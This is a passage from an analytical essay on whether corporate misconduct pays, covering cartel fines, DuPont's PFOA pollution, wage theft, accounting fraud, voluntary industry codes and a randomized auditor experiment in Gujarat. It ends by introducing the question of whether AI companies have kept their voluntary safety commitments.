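The size of the overcharge matters even more. More than 80% of the fines were large enough to deter if cartels raise prices by 5%, but only about a third were if they raise prices by 30%, in the middle scenario for how strongly customers react to prices. Combe and Monnier partly relied on Connor's figures of 20% for domestic cartels and 30% for international ones. Rachidi Kotchoni and Allain's co-author Boyer argue that such figures are inflated, partly because journals prefer to publish striking results. After correcting Connor's database for this and other errors, they put the median overcharge at about 14% instead of 23%.

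That correction would weaken Connor and Lande's result but not overturn it. If estimates of overcharges in the American cases were too high by the same proportion, sanctions would have taken about 60% of the typical cartel's gain instead of under 40%, and the cartel would still have made money.

European cartels seem to have done worse. Allain and colleagues estimate that 50% to 80% of the fines were at least as large as the company's whole gain from the cartel. Fines in Europe also rose from €293 million in 1995–1999 to €9.4 billion in 2005–2009.

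In the 2013 version of their study, Allain and colleagues concluded that most recent fines were large enough to deter. In the published version (2015), they say only that this was true in "a significant number of cases", which fits the evidence better.

### DuPont's choice in 1984

In May 1984, DuPont executives met to discuss PFOA, which the company had just found in the drinking water near its West Virginia plant. They already knew the chemical was toxic and built up in the human body. According to internal documents that Shapira and Zingales studied, the executives considered three options: stop using PFOA, which would put $100 million to $200 million of annual profit at risk; keep using it but incinerate the waste; or carry on as before. DuPont chose to carry on and more than doubled production.

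The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales converted the running costs into a single sum using an interest rate of 5.6%, which is the 9.8% that short-term government debt paid in 1984 minus expected inflation of 4.2%. At that rate, $1 million a year forever is worth $1 million ÷ 0.056, or about $17.8 million. Adding construction gives $18.8 million.

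The penalties came much later. To find what each was worth in 1984, Shapira and Zingales divided it by 1.098 for every year that had passed:

| Year | Penalty | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |
| 2005 | Drinking-water class action, including a health study and medical monitoring | $457 million | $64 million |
| 2005 | Settlement with the EPA for withholding information | $16.5 million | $2 million |
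| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 personal injury claims | $670 million | $31 million |
| Total | | $1,144 million | $97 million |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million, which gives a break-even probability of 18.8 ÷ 100, or about 19%. In their introduction, they say slightly inaccurately that $1 billion paid in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984. Discounted at 9.8% a year, it was worth only $46 million. The total is about $100 million because DuPont incurred more than 40% of the cost earlier, in 2005.

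DuPont ultimately saved $18.8 million by skipping the incinerator but incurred penalties worth $97 million, leaving it about $78 million worse off in 1984 dollars. The case is still evidence that pollution can be a good bet in advance.

The harm to other people was much larger than either figure. Shapira and Zingales estimated the health costs at $369 million or more in 1984 dollars, nearly 20 times the cost of the incinerator. They counted only six diseases among the 70,000 people living closest to the plant, and used the lowest plausible rates of illness. Even so, the estimate includes 21 extra cases of kidney cancer and 140 of thyroid disease every year.

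### Did DuPont have reason to expect it would escape?

Shapira and Zingales could only infer how DuPont's executives saw the risk in 1984, but they give several reasons to think it was below 19%. The EPA relied on companies to report dangers themselves, and most didn't. In 1991 it offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that handed over information they should already have reported. It received 11,000 reports, about four times as many as in the previous 15 years.

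Shapira and Zingales also point to a run of bad luck for DuPont:

- A farmer whose cattle had died found his way, through a family connection, to Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files.
- DuPont's managers and lawyers wrote candidly in emails without realising that a court could make the company hand them over.
- West Virginia's highest court had just started letting people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. A similar case against 3M, which supplied DuPont with PFOA, stalled in Minnesota because courts there did not allow this.
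- Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview. The resulting study of about 65,000 people helped link PFOA to the six diseases.

If each of these four events had an independent 50% chance of happening, all four would happen about 6% of the time. DuPont's risk of being caught was higher than that, because it could have been caught in other ways. A different lawyer might have taken the case, or 3M might have disclosed more. The four events were also not fully independent, since a determined lawyer makes several of them more likely.

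Some of DuPont's records suggest that it took the risk seriously. Insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued", so they presumably didn't think the chance of a lawsuit was negligible. They could plausibly still have put the risk of large penalties below 19%, but the evidence doesn't establish that they did.

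The 19% break-even probability is also less precise than it sounds, and two changes to the calculation would make polluting look like a better bet. First, the calculation uses short-term interest rates, which are an odd choice for payments 20 or 30 years away. Using the ten-year rate from May 1984, 13.5%, throughout would raise the break-even probability to about 27%. Second, an incinerator could not have removed the PFOA that DuPont had released since 1951, so the company would probably have faced some of the lawsuits anyway. If the incinerator had prevented only half of the penalties, the break-even probability would be nearly 40%.

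Settlements after 2017 make the pollution look slightly less profitable. In 2023 DuPont and two companies split off from it, Chemours and Corteva, agreed to pay $1.185 billion to American water suppliers over PFOA and related chemicals. Most of those suppliers are nowhere near the West Virginia plant, but even the whole amount comes to only about $31 million when discounted to 1984. Counting all of it lowers the break-even probability from 19% to about 15%. A further $5 billion paid in 2025 would lower it to 8%.

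At 8%, polluting would no longer clearly be a good bet. But reaching that point would take more than $7 billion in penalties, when DuPont could have avoided much of the harm for $18.8 million. A delay of three or four decades protected the company far more than any leniency in the settlements.

### Underpaid wages

The profit from misconduct is easier to calculate when an employer pays less than the legal minimum, because the gain is the wages withheld. Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA*, compared this gain with the penalties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the American law on minimum wages and overtime. According to MIT Sloan, she analysed typical first-time, repeat and wilful offenders separately.

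The latest version of this work, Stansbury (2025), puts the break-even probability of detection by the Department of Labor at 47% to 83%. When caught, an employer at the top of that range pays about $1.20 for every dollar it withheld, a net loss of 20 cents, while one at the bottom pays about $2.13. Workers who sue successfully can recover more, so a 25% chance of losing such a lawsuit would be enough to deter a typical employer. In Britain the break-even probability is 44% to 56%.

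The actual odds are much lower for many employers. Even in high-risk industries, the chance of an investigation in a given year is typically below 10%, according to a 2021 opinion column in The Daily World, a local American newspaper. At 9% a year, the chance of an investigation would reach 47% only after nearly seven years of underpaying. By then, workers could usually claim only the last two or three years of unpaid wages. Criminal charges are rarer still, with 14 prosecutions of companies for wage theft between 1999 and 2018.

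Firing a worker for trying to organise a union is also illegal in the United States, and the penalty is even weaker. The employer isn't fined, but has to offer the job back and make up the lost pay, minus whatever the worker has earned elsewhere in the meantime. For most companies, this comes to tens of thousands of dollars at most. Stansbury calculates that an illegal firing can be worthwhile for the employer if it makes a union even 0.15% to 2% less likely.

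## How often does misconduct pay, and whom does it pay?

Price-fixing probably pays more often than not. For most other kinds of misconduct, nobody knows how often it pays, because researchers almost never see what uncaught offenders earned. Accounting fraud usually costs shareholders money once it is discovered, but in a study of severe American cases, about a third of the executives ended up richer.

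### The share of episodes that pay

A few huge gains can make misconduct profitable on average even if most schemes lose money. The share of schemes that pay is therefore a separate question from expected value:

**share that pay = (share never caught × share of those that gained) + (share caught × share of those still ahead)**

Suppose the authorities catch a third of all schemes, and a tenth of those still make money after penalties. If 80% of the uncaught schemes make money, 57% of all schemes pay. If only 40% of the uncaught schemes make money, the overall share is 30%.

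| Misconduct | Never caught | Of those, share that gained | Of those caught, share still ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting fraud | About 67% (measured) | Unknown | Probably few (modelled) |
| Foreign bribery | About 94% (modelled) | Unknown | Probably under half (modelled) |
| Price-fixing, US | Unknown | Unknown | More than half (modelled) |
| Pollution | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, though DuPont lost money |
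| Underpaid wages | Unknown | Nearly all (modelled) | Few, unless it went on for years (modelled) |

The third column is almost empty. Wages are the exception, because an employer that nobody catches keeps the money it withheld.

How often bribery pays depends almost entirely on the schemes that were never caught, since they make up 94% of the total and their returns are unknown. The best clue is Cheung and colleagues' finding that the median bribe earned shareholders roughly nothing, even before any penalty. If uncaught bribes did about as well, only around half of them paid.

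The answer is firmer for price-fixing. More than half of the cartels in Connor and Lande's study kept some of their gain after penalties, and an uncaught cartel pays no penalties. So if uncaught cartels raised prices about as much as the others, most cartels profit, whatever the detection rate. The main doubt is about cartels that fell apart before raising prices much, because authorities may seldom hear about them. European fines have also taken a larger share of the gain.

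### Why escaping detection isn't the same as profiting

A scheme can fail without anyone exposing it. An official may take a bribe and give the contract to someone else, or one member of a cartel may quietly undercut the rest. A scheme can also succeed but gain the company nothing, if the company would have won the contract anyway.

Hiding misconduct costs money too. Dyck and colleagues give the example of Olympus, a Japanese company that for two decades concealed a $730 million loss from 1990. It hid the loss partly through bad acquisitions, which alone cost it $300 million. The fraudulent fund manager Bernie Madoff paid his employees lavishly to keep quiet, and they also stole from him. Customers and staff who suspect something may leave, or ask for better terms to stay.

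### What fraud costs shareholders

Dyck and colleagues tried to put a figure on all this. They took the cost of a detected fraud to be 25% of a company's equity value, meaning the market value of its shares, and the cost of an undetected fraud to be 10.9%. With a third of frauds detected, the average is

**(0.33 × 25%) + (0.67 × 10.9%) = about 16% of equity value**

If 10% of large companies are committing fraud in an average year, the cost is 1.6% of the value of all American shares (interval 1.2% to 2.2%). That was $254 billion in 2004 and $830 billion in 2021, excluding losses to lenders, suppliers and employees.

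The 25% is the reputational part of the 38% fall in value that Karpoff and colleagues found in their accounting study. De Batz and Kočenda's results suggest that losses this large are typical only of serious cases.

The 10.9% figure is less reliable. Dyck and colleagues took it from *Earnings Manipulation and Expected Returns* (Beneish, Lee and Nichols, 2013), a study of how to pick stocks. Companies that the study's model scored as likely earnings manipulators had lower share returns than others, and Dyck and colleagues treat the yearly gap as the cost of hidden fraud.

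This estimate has several problems. *CSI*, LeCompte's summary for investors of a 2011 draft of the stock-picking study, reports that the model flagged 14.5% of companies, and some of those were surely honest. The model also flagged 12 of the 17 most prominent frauds of 1998–2002 in advance. Those companies' shares presumably collapsed when the frauds came out, so the estimate for undetected frauds would include the cost of some detected ones. In the draft, flagged companies trailed unflagged ones by 9.7 percentage points, but 3.1 of those points came from unflagged companies doing well rather than flagged ones doing badly.

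Beneish and colleagues say their score works because it forecasts changes in accruals, the part of profit that a company has booked but not yet received in cash. When that profit doesn't last, an overpriced share falls back to a reasonable price. Karpoff and colleagues removed this kind of correction from their estimate of lost reputation, so counting it as a cost of fraud here is inconsistent.

The calculation also counts the losses from some detected frauds more than once. A company loses the 25% once, when the fraud comes out, but the 10% includes every company with a fraud under way in a given year, so a three-year fraud is counted as three losses. The size of the error depends on how long frauds last. Alawadhi and colleagues put the average violation at 3.1 years, though the periods covered by class actions can be closer to one year.

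If frauds last two years and flagged companies lose only the 6.6 points a year by which they underperformed in the draft, the average cost falls from about 16% to 8.5%, and the 2021 total falls from $830 billion to about $450 billion.

Even that may be too high. The original method implies that detected fraud cost shareholders more than $130 billion in 2004 alone. Yet the 384 companies in Karpoff and colleagues' study lost $101.5 billion in reputation over 25 years. Share values were lower for most of that time, and many frauds never lead to an enforcement action, but I doubt these two differences explain the whole gap. Dyck and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, but I would be surprised if it were. Still, fraud is probably a bad deal for the shareholders of the average company that commits it, as their result suggests.

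### What happens to the managers

The people who decide to commit fraud face different consequences from the company's owners. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) tracked all 2,206 people whom the American authorities held responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the cases, 93% had lost their jobs, mostly because the company fired them. Twenty-eight percent faced criminal charges and penalties, including prison sentences that averaged 4.3 years. Many also paid fines, lost money on their own shares or faced limits on their future employment.

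Some of the 93% would have left anyway, since these cases last for years. But given the figures, it is hard to argue that managers get off lightly once the authorities name them.

Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2020), in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, looked at 37 executives in SEC cases, and at executives in 100 class actions and 100 restatements that had caused very large falls in share prices. They compared what each executive gained and lost, and found that 32.9% had a net gain even after the misconduct was discovered. The share was 8.1% in the SEC cases, 27.7% in the class actions and 43.5% in the restatements.

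In a 2018 draft by Amiram and colleagues, which put the overall share at 25.9%, the average executive gained $10.1 million. About $8 million of this was the rise in value of shares they held, roughly $1.5 million came from selling shares and options, and only $0.6 million came from bonuses. The average cost was $26.7 million, mainly from the later fall in the shares and from lost future pay. The median gain was $0.9 million, and the median cost was $4.4 million.

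Companies fired 39% of the executives, and 64% of those found another job, usually at a small private company. The executives who came out ahead were rarely fired (only 7% were) and tended to own fewer shares, so they had less to lose when the share price fell.

These results probably overstate how many guilty managers profit. Amiram and colleagues left out anyone under investigation by the Justice Department, who might have gone to prison. In the restatement cases, they assumed that the chief executive and finance chief were responsible, although nobody had accused them of fraud. Courts had dismissed nearly half of the class actions, and excluding those cases lowers the share of executives in that group who came out ahead from 24% to 14%. Leaving out bonuses, which some executives would have earned honestly, lowers the draft's overall figure from 25.9% to 16.8%.

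All of these executives worked at companies whose problems came to light. If the chance of discovery were 31%, more than half of them would have expected to gain.

### Why managers commit fraud that hurts shareholders

If a fraud will cost shareholders $50 million on average, a chief executive who owns 1% of the company bears $500,000 of that loss. If the executive also gains $2 million from bonuses and well-timed share sales, the fraud pays off for them unless avoiding the risk of dismissal or prison is worth more than $1.5 million to them. The other shareholders lose $49.5 million without having a say in the decision.

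When shareholders sue, the company or its insurer usually pays the settlement, which further weakens the executive's incentive to avoid misconduct. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* describes a decade in which American companies became less likely to be prosecuted and individuals less likely to face criminal liability, while corporate fines grew. Shareholders bear the larger fines, though most of them knew nothing about the offence. Executives also tend to expect to get away with misconduct. In Dichev and colleagues' survey, 60% of chief financial officers thought that companies misreport because they don't expect anyone to notice.

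Bribery, by contrast, mostly benefits the company. Karpoff and colleagues conclude that companies pay bribes to win profitable projects, and that managers are not enriching themselves at shareholders' expense. Officials received about 18% of the value of what they sold, leaving most of it to the company. Employees bore some of the risk, and courts sent 31 people to prison for an average of 15 months.

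The older figures on punishment come from a period of stricter enforcement. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries in 1H FY 2026* counts only five SEC actions against listed companies and their subsidiaries in the six months to March 2026, the fewest in the first half of a financial year for at least 16 years. Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 92 actions of all kinds, compared with an average of 225 for 2018–2025, although cases against individuals alone reached a record high. The SEC (2026) says that two-thirds of its new standalone cases in the year to September charged at least one person. Many of those people may be brokers or small-time fraudsters, so the figure doesn't show that executives of large companies face more risk than before.

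### Why most companies comply most of the time

If bribery pays so well, it's odd that more companies don't do it. Karpoff and colleagues' model implies that about 77% of American-listed companies with foreign sales never ran a lasting bribery scheme in 36 years. About 90% of large companies were not committing securities fraud in an average year.

Part of the answer is that the profits in these studies come from companies that chose to offend, which presumably had the best opportunities to gain from it. Known bribe-payers tended to have weak operating results and were often in oil and gas, pharmaceuticals or heavy manufacturing. A supermarket chain that operates only in countries with little corruption has nobody worth bribing, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how it would act if it did.

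A sales manager who might go to prison for a contract that mostly benefits shareholders has good reason to refuse it, even if the company would profit on average. Many people also obey the law because they think breaking it is wrong. Data on penalties can't separate these motives, so widespread compliance could reflect deterrence, ordinary honesty, or both.

The share of companies that commit fraud at some point can be much larger than the share committing it at any one time. If a tenth of large companies are committing fraud at any one time, each fraud lasts three years, and all companies are equally likely to start one, then roughly half would commit fraud at some point in twenty years. That share would be lower if the same companies kept offending.

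### Repeat offenders

Some companies reoffend after resolving a criminal case. Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said in 2022 that 10% to 20% of corporate criminal resolutions involve repeat offenders, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Monaco Memo Reverberates in SEC Approach to Recidivism* (2022). Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* counts 38 corporations that faced a new federal criminal case after a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid conviction if it meets certain conditions. Of these, 24 received another such agreement.

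Monaco's figure is the share of cases that involve a company with a record, which is different from the share of punished companies that offend again. It also has to be compared with the share expected by chance. At the 0.5% yearly chance of a criminal sanction mentioned earlier, about 5% of listed companies would have a record from the past ten years and nearly 10% from the past twenty, even if sanctions fell at random. By that rough standard, repeat offenders are between one and four times as common as chance would produce. Some of any excess may reflect company size, since large companies have more employees who might break the law.

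How common repeat offending appears among cartel members depends heavily on how it is defined. The law firm Hausfeld's review, *99 Antitrust Problems Is Recidivism One*, contrasts a narrow definition, which requires that a company had a chance to choose between obeying the law and breaking it again, with broader ones that include companies colluding in several markets. Only the narrow definition tests deterrence, because a company that joined three cartels before anyone caught it had not yet been penalised. PYMNTS's *Antitrust Recidivism* (2026) argues that true reoffending is rare in the United States and that people often mischaracterise repeat cases.

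Low rates of repeat offending are not very reassuring either, because they count only companies that the authorities caught twice. If the authorities catch 10% of punished companies again, and detect a third of offences, about 30% may have reoffended. The true figure would be lower if the authorities watch known offenders more closely, and higher if those companies have learned to hide their offences. The rates also don't measure how many other companies a penalty has deterred from offending.

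## Do voluntary codes and outside inspectors change what companies do?

Voluntary codes often change little when nobody outside a company checks whether it keeps them. The American chemical industry's best-known code did not reduce its members' pollution and may have increased it. Adding outside inspectors later had no measurable effect. But in an Indian experiment, inspectors became far more honest once factories could no longer choose and pay them, and the worst polluters cut their pollution.

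Most of this evidence concerns pollution and accidents, because these are among the few areas where researchers can compare what companies promised with clear records of what they did.

### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt.

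The code contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for pollution. It called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the association, which never expelled a company for falling short.

Companies did not always keep even the easy promises. The code required them to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 campaigners phoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about those policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% of the plants responded, and only 17% of those answered every question.

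King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code reduced pollution. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using a public register in which American plants must report the toxic chemicals they release. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry:

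**relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size and branch**

Members improved on this measure more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but few companies joined or left during the period, so that comparison rested on little data. Neither test gave any sign that the code had helped.

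Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the same years. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A member could therefore truthfully announce large cuts in pollution that the code had not helped cause.

The data have weaknesses. Plants report their own emissions, so members might have looked dirtier because they measured more carefully. King and Lenox also had to estimate the size of plants in earlier years, partly from a production index that plants filled in inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report 0.8, 8 or 80 on the index.

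Members may also have differed from other companies in ways that these comparisons missed. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by looking for reasons for membership that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more willing to take part in Responsible Care. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then become a member too, for a reason that should not directly affect its own pollution. The method would fail if cleaning up in New Jersey also made it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana, for example because the two plants shared technology.

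The final version of their study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. Relative to a plant's size, the estimated increase was 15.1%. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, the corresponding estimate ranged from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. The size of any increase is therefore uncertain, but a large reduction would be hard to reconcile with either version.

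### Joining for cover

A code might raise pollution if companies use it as a substitute for cleaning up. King and Lenox describe it as a possible "smoke screen". Outsiders could learn something about which companies were serious if each responded to public pressure in its own way, but companies that all sign the same code look alike. After an accident, a member can also cite the code as evidence that it was following accepted practice.

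This protection helps the worst performers most, since they are the most likely to face lawsuits, inspections and protests. It works only while outsiders can't easily measure what members do. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes a related problem, free riding. Because the whole industry shares the harm when a code fails, each company has a reason to leave the effort to others.

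King and Lenox found that companies with higher emissions than similar companies were more likely to be members of the association in 1990. This is only weak evidence that they joined to deflect scrutiny, because the association imposed the code on its existing members, many of which had joined before the code existed. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to be members, and they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Some dirty companies may have wanted to learn from cleaner ones. King and Lenox also saw no rush of dirty companies into the programme after 1990, or of clean ones out of it.

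Whatever companies' motives for joining, membership was a poor guide to how they behaved and did not indicate low emissions.

### What outside certification changed

The association began offering voluntary reviews by other companies in 1996. In response to criticism, it began requiring every member in 2005 to obtain certification from an independent auditing firm. Members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certification every three years.

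Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 to test the new certification rule. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants, and found no statistically detectable effect. Li and colleagues did a similar test for workplace accidents at 1,460 plants and also found no significant effect, even on fatal accidents.

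These results don't rule out a small benefit, but it is not surprising that certification did so little. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), an earlier draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, the auditors checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and assessing progress. They did not check whether its emissions were low, so a heavily polluting plant with such a system could pass.

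The code had also become less demanding compared with the law. In 1988, laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities the code required. By 2002 they covered 75%, so even perfect inspection would mostly have enforced what companies already had to do.

### Codes that did better

Responsible Care may have made plants safer in its early years. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, examined work accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had significantly fewer of these accidents than comparable non-members between 1988 and 2001. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no such advantage, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up.

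It makes sense that the code worked better for accidents than for pollution. An explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its equipment, so advice on preventing one is worth following even if nobody checks. Most of the harm from pollution falls on other people, so a company has less reason to follow advice on reducing it.

Results for other programmes are mixed:

- ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. The two most systematic studies found that certified plants cut pollution more than others did, though a third found no link between certification and lower emissions. Companies choose to seek this certificate, so some of them may have been planning to clean up anyway.
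- The US government's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of certain chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Several studies credit it with real reductions, and several others found none.

Darnall and Sides combined nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes and concluded that these programmes fall short of expectations, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). *Study* also reported that specific, challenging goals lead to better performance. Responsible Care, however, let companies set their own goals.

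The most encouraging case is American nuclear power. Drawing on work by the political scientist Joseph Rees, King and Lenox report that the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, greatly reduced the risk of accidents. If a member ignored the institute, it could call on the government regulator. It twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and once the regulator ordered a shutdown. Cooperation was also easier because the industry had few companies and they competed little with each other.

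King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes in other industries similarly rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, together with a clear and impartial way to judge whether members comply.

### Promises to self-police

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep a promise to police themselves, using data on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

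Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, sums up Short and Toffel's work by saying that regulators' "watchful eyes" matter more than their "shaking fists". The finding about threats may arise because a company under threat makes a promise just to get the regulator to go away, while one that volunteers may already intend to change. Regulators also presumably threaten the plants they trust least. The result therefore doesn't show that penalties are useless, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

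In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that plants that committed to self-policing went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, on average. But the evidence was strong only for plants that already had clean records. They found no evidence of improvement at plants with a history of violations.

So the promise was most reliable from companies that already had clean records and least needed to make it. Toffel and Short also found strong evidence that regulators reduced their scrutiny of plants with clean records that had promised to police themselves, but no evidence that they did so for plants with a history of violations. Continuing to watch those plants closely seems a sensible use of inspectors' time.

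### An experiment with factory inspectors in India

Outside inspectors can also fail to do their job. Since 1996 a court order in the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each factory three times a year, measure the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator.

Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for filing a false report. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), while factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

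For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly selected about half of the 473 factories subject to these audits in two industrial regions and changed the rules for that half.

| | Ordinary rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
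| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay, in the second year only |

Engineers from independent colleges did the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. They measured the same pollutants at the same spots. In the second year, the researchers used the results to set auditors' pay. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest earned 40,000.

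Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took measurements at factories under the ordinary rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found that 59% were over it.

| | Ordinary rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| False passes, all pollutants | 29% of readings | 5% of readings |
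| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |

The first row shows the gap between the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit and the share that the engineers found to be within it. The new rules cut this gap by about 80%. The other two rows cover readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where an auditor who invents figures might place them to avoid attention. Under the new rules, auditors still reported suspiciously many readings in this range.

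In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports from the two groups of factories and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to pass under the new rules. The reform therefore worked by changing auditors' incentives, not just attracting more honest auditors.

### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues surveyed pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules, a modest fall compared with how widely readings vary. The fall was mostly in water pollution and almost entirely at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

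This pattern probably arose because the regulator seldom punished small violations severely. Factories less than 50% over the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity or water in under 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for factories over ten times the limit. An honest report was likely to bring severe punishment only for the worst polluters, which were also the factories that cut their pollution.

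The average fall in pollution is also sensitive to a few very dirty factories under the ordinary rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because other samples from the same factories were also far above average. The evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

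### What made the inspections work

Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, and some of their other evidence supports this.

Random assignment mattered because a factory that can pick its auditor will tend to pick a lenient one. Paying auditors more would not have solved this, since they could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing figures. In every other audit market that Duflo and colleagues know of, including ISO 14001 certification, the audited company hires its auditor directly. The chemical industry modelled its own certification on ISO 14001. In accounting, as described earlier, half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within a year.

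Inspectors also need direct access to the evidence. In Gujarat they could take their own samples from the pipe or chimney, whereas the chemical industry's certifiers mainly looked at management systems. But access isn't enough, because Gujarat's ordinary auditors had it too and many didn't use it. Factories also knew when the auditor was coming, so they could turn on their filters for the day, much as American counties cut pollution when they knew the monitors would be running. The engineers' visits were unannounced, so they were harder to prepare for.

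Those repeat visits made it risky for an auditor to take a bribe or skip the measurements. Soon after engineers checked one of an auditor's readings, that auditor also reported more accurately at factories still under the ordinary rules, so the visits may have improved behaviour there too. Duflo and colleagues treat this second effect as tentative because they did not design the experiment to test it.

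The fourth element was a consequence for failure, for both the auditor and the factory. When accuracy began to affect auditors' pay in the second year, the pollution they reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its previous trend. That suggests the money mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. Factories had reason to fear a bad report because the regulator had cut off electricity or water at about 10% of them in the year before the study. If the regulator had ignored the reports, better auditing might have made them more accurate without reducing pollution.

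### The cost and limits of inspection

The new system cost about $1,300 per factory, including what factories spent on pollution equipment. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, but call these figures "far from definitive". They had to use estimates of pollution's harm from other settings, and they left out the cost of running the new equipment.

In each year of the experiment, roughly 30% of factories submitted no audit, under both sets of rules. Some had a legitimate reason, such as having closed, but others risked a penalty. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

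Random assignment is harder when the inspector needs a long time to understand the company. A financial auditor may spend months learning a client's books, so assigning a new one every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, but these give the auditor and the company more time to grow close.

Repeat measurements work best when two honest inspectors would get nearly the same answer, as they should when measuring sulphur dioxide in a chimney. Honest inspectors can disagree about whether a company has taken reasonable care, so a conflicting second opinion on that question is much weaker evidence that the first inspector lied.

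## Have AI companies kept the safety promises that can be checked?

AI companies have kept some of the safety promises that outsiders can check, met several others late, and rewritten some of the most demanding ones before having to act on them. Many promises concern conduct inside the company, and there is usually too little public evidence to tell whether companies have kept them.

The promises come from three main sources. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, nine of which had also signed the White House commitments, promised to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a policy that lists the dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what the company will do if it finds them. The third source is the frameworks, which contain further promises.

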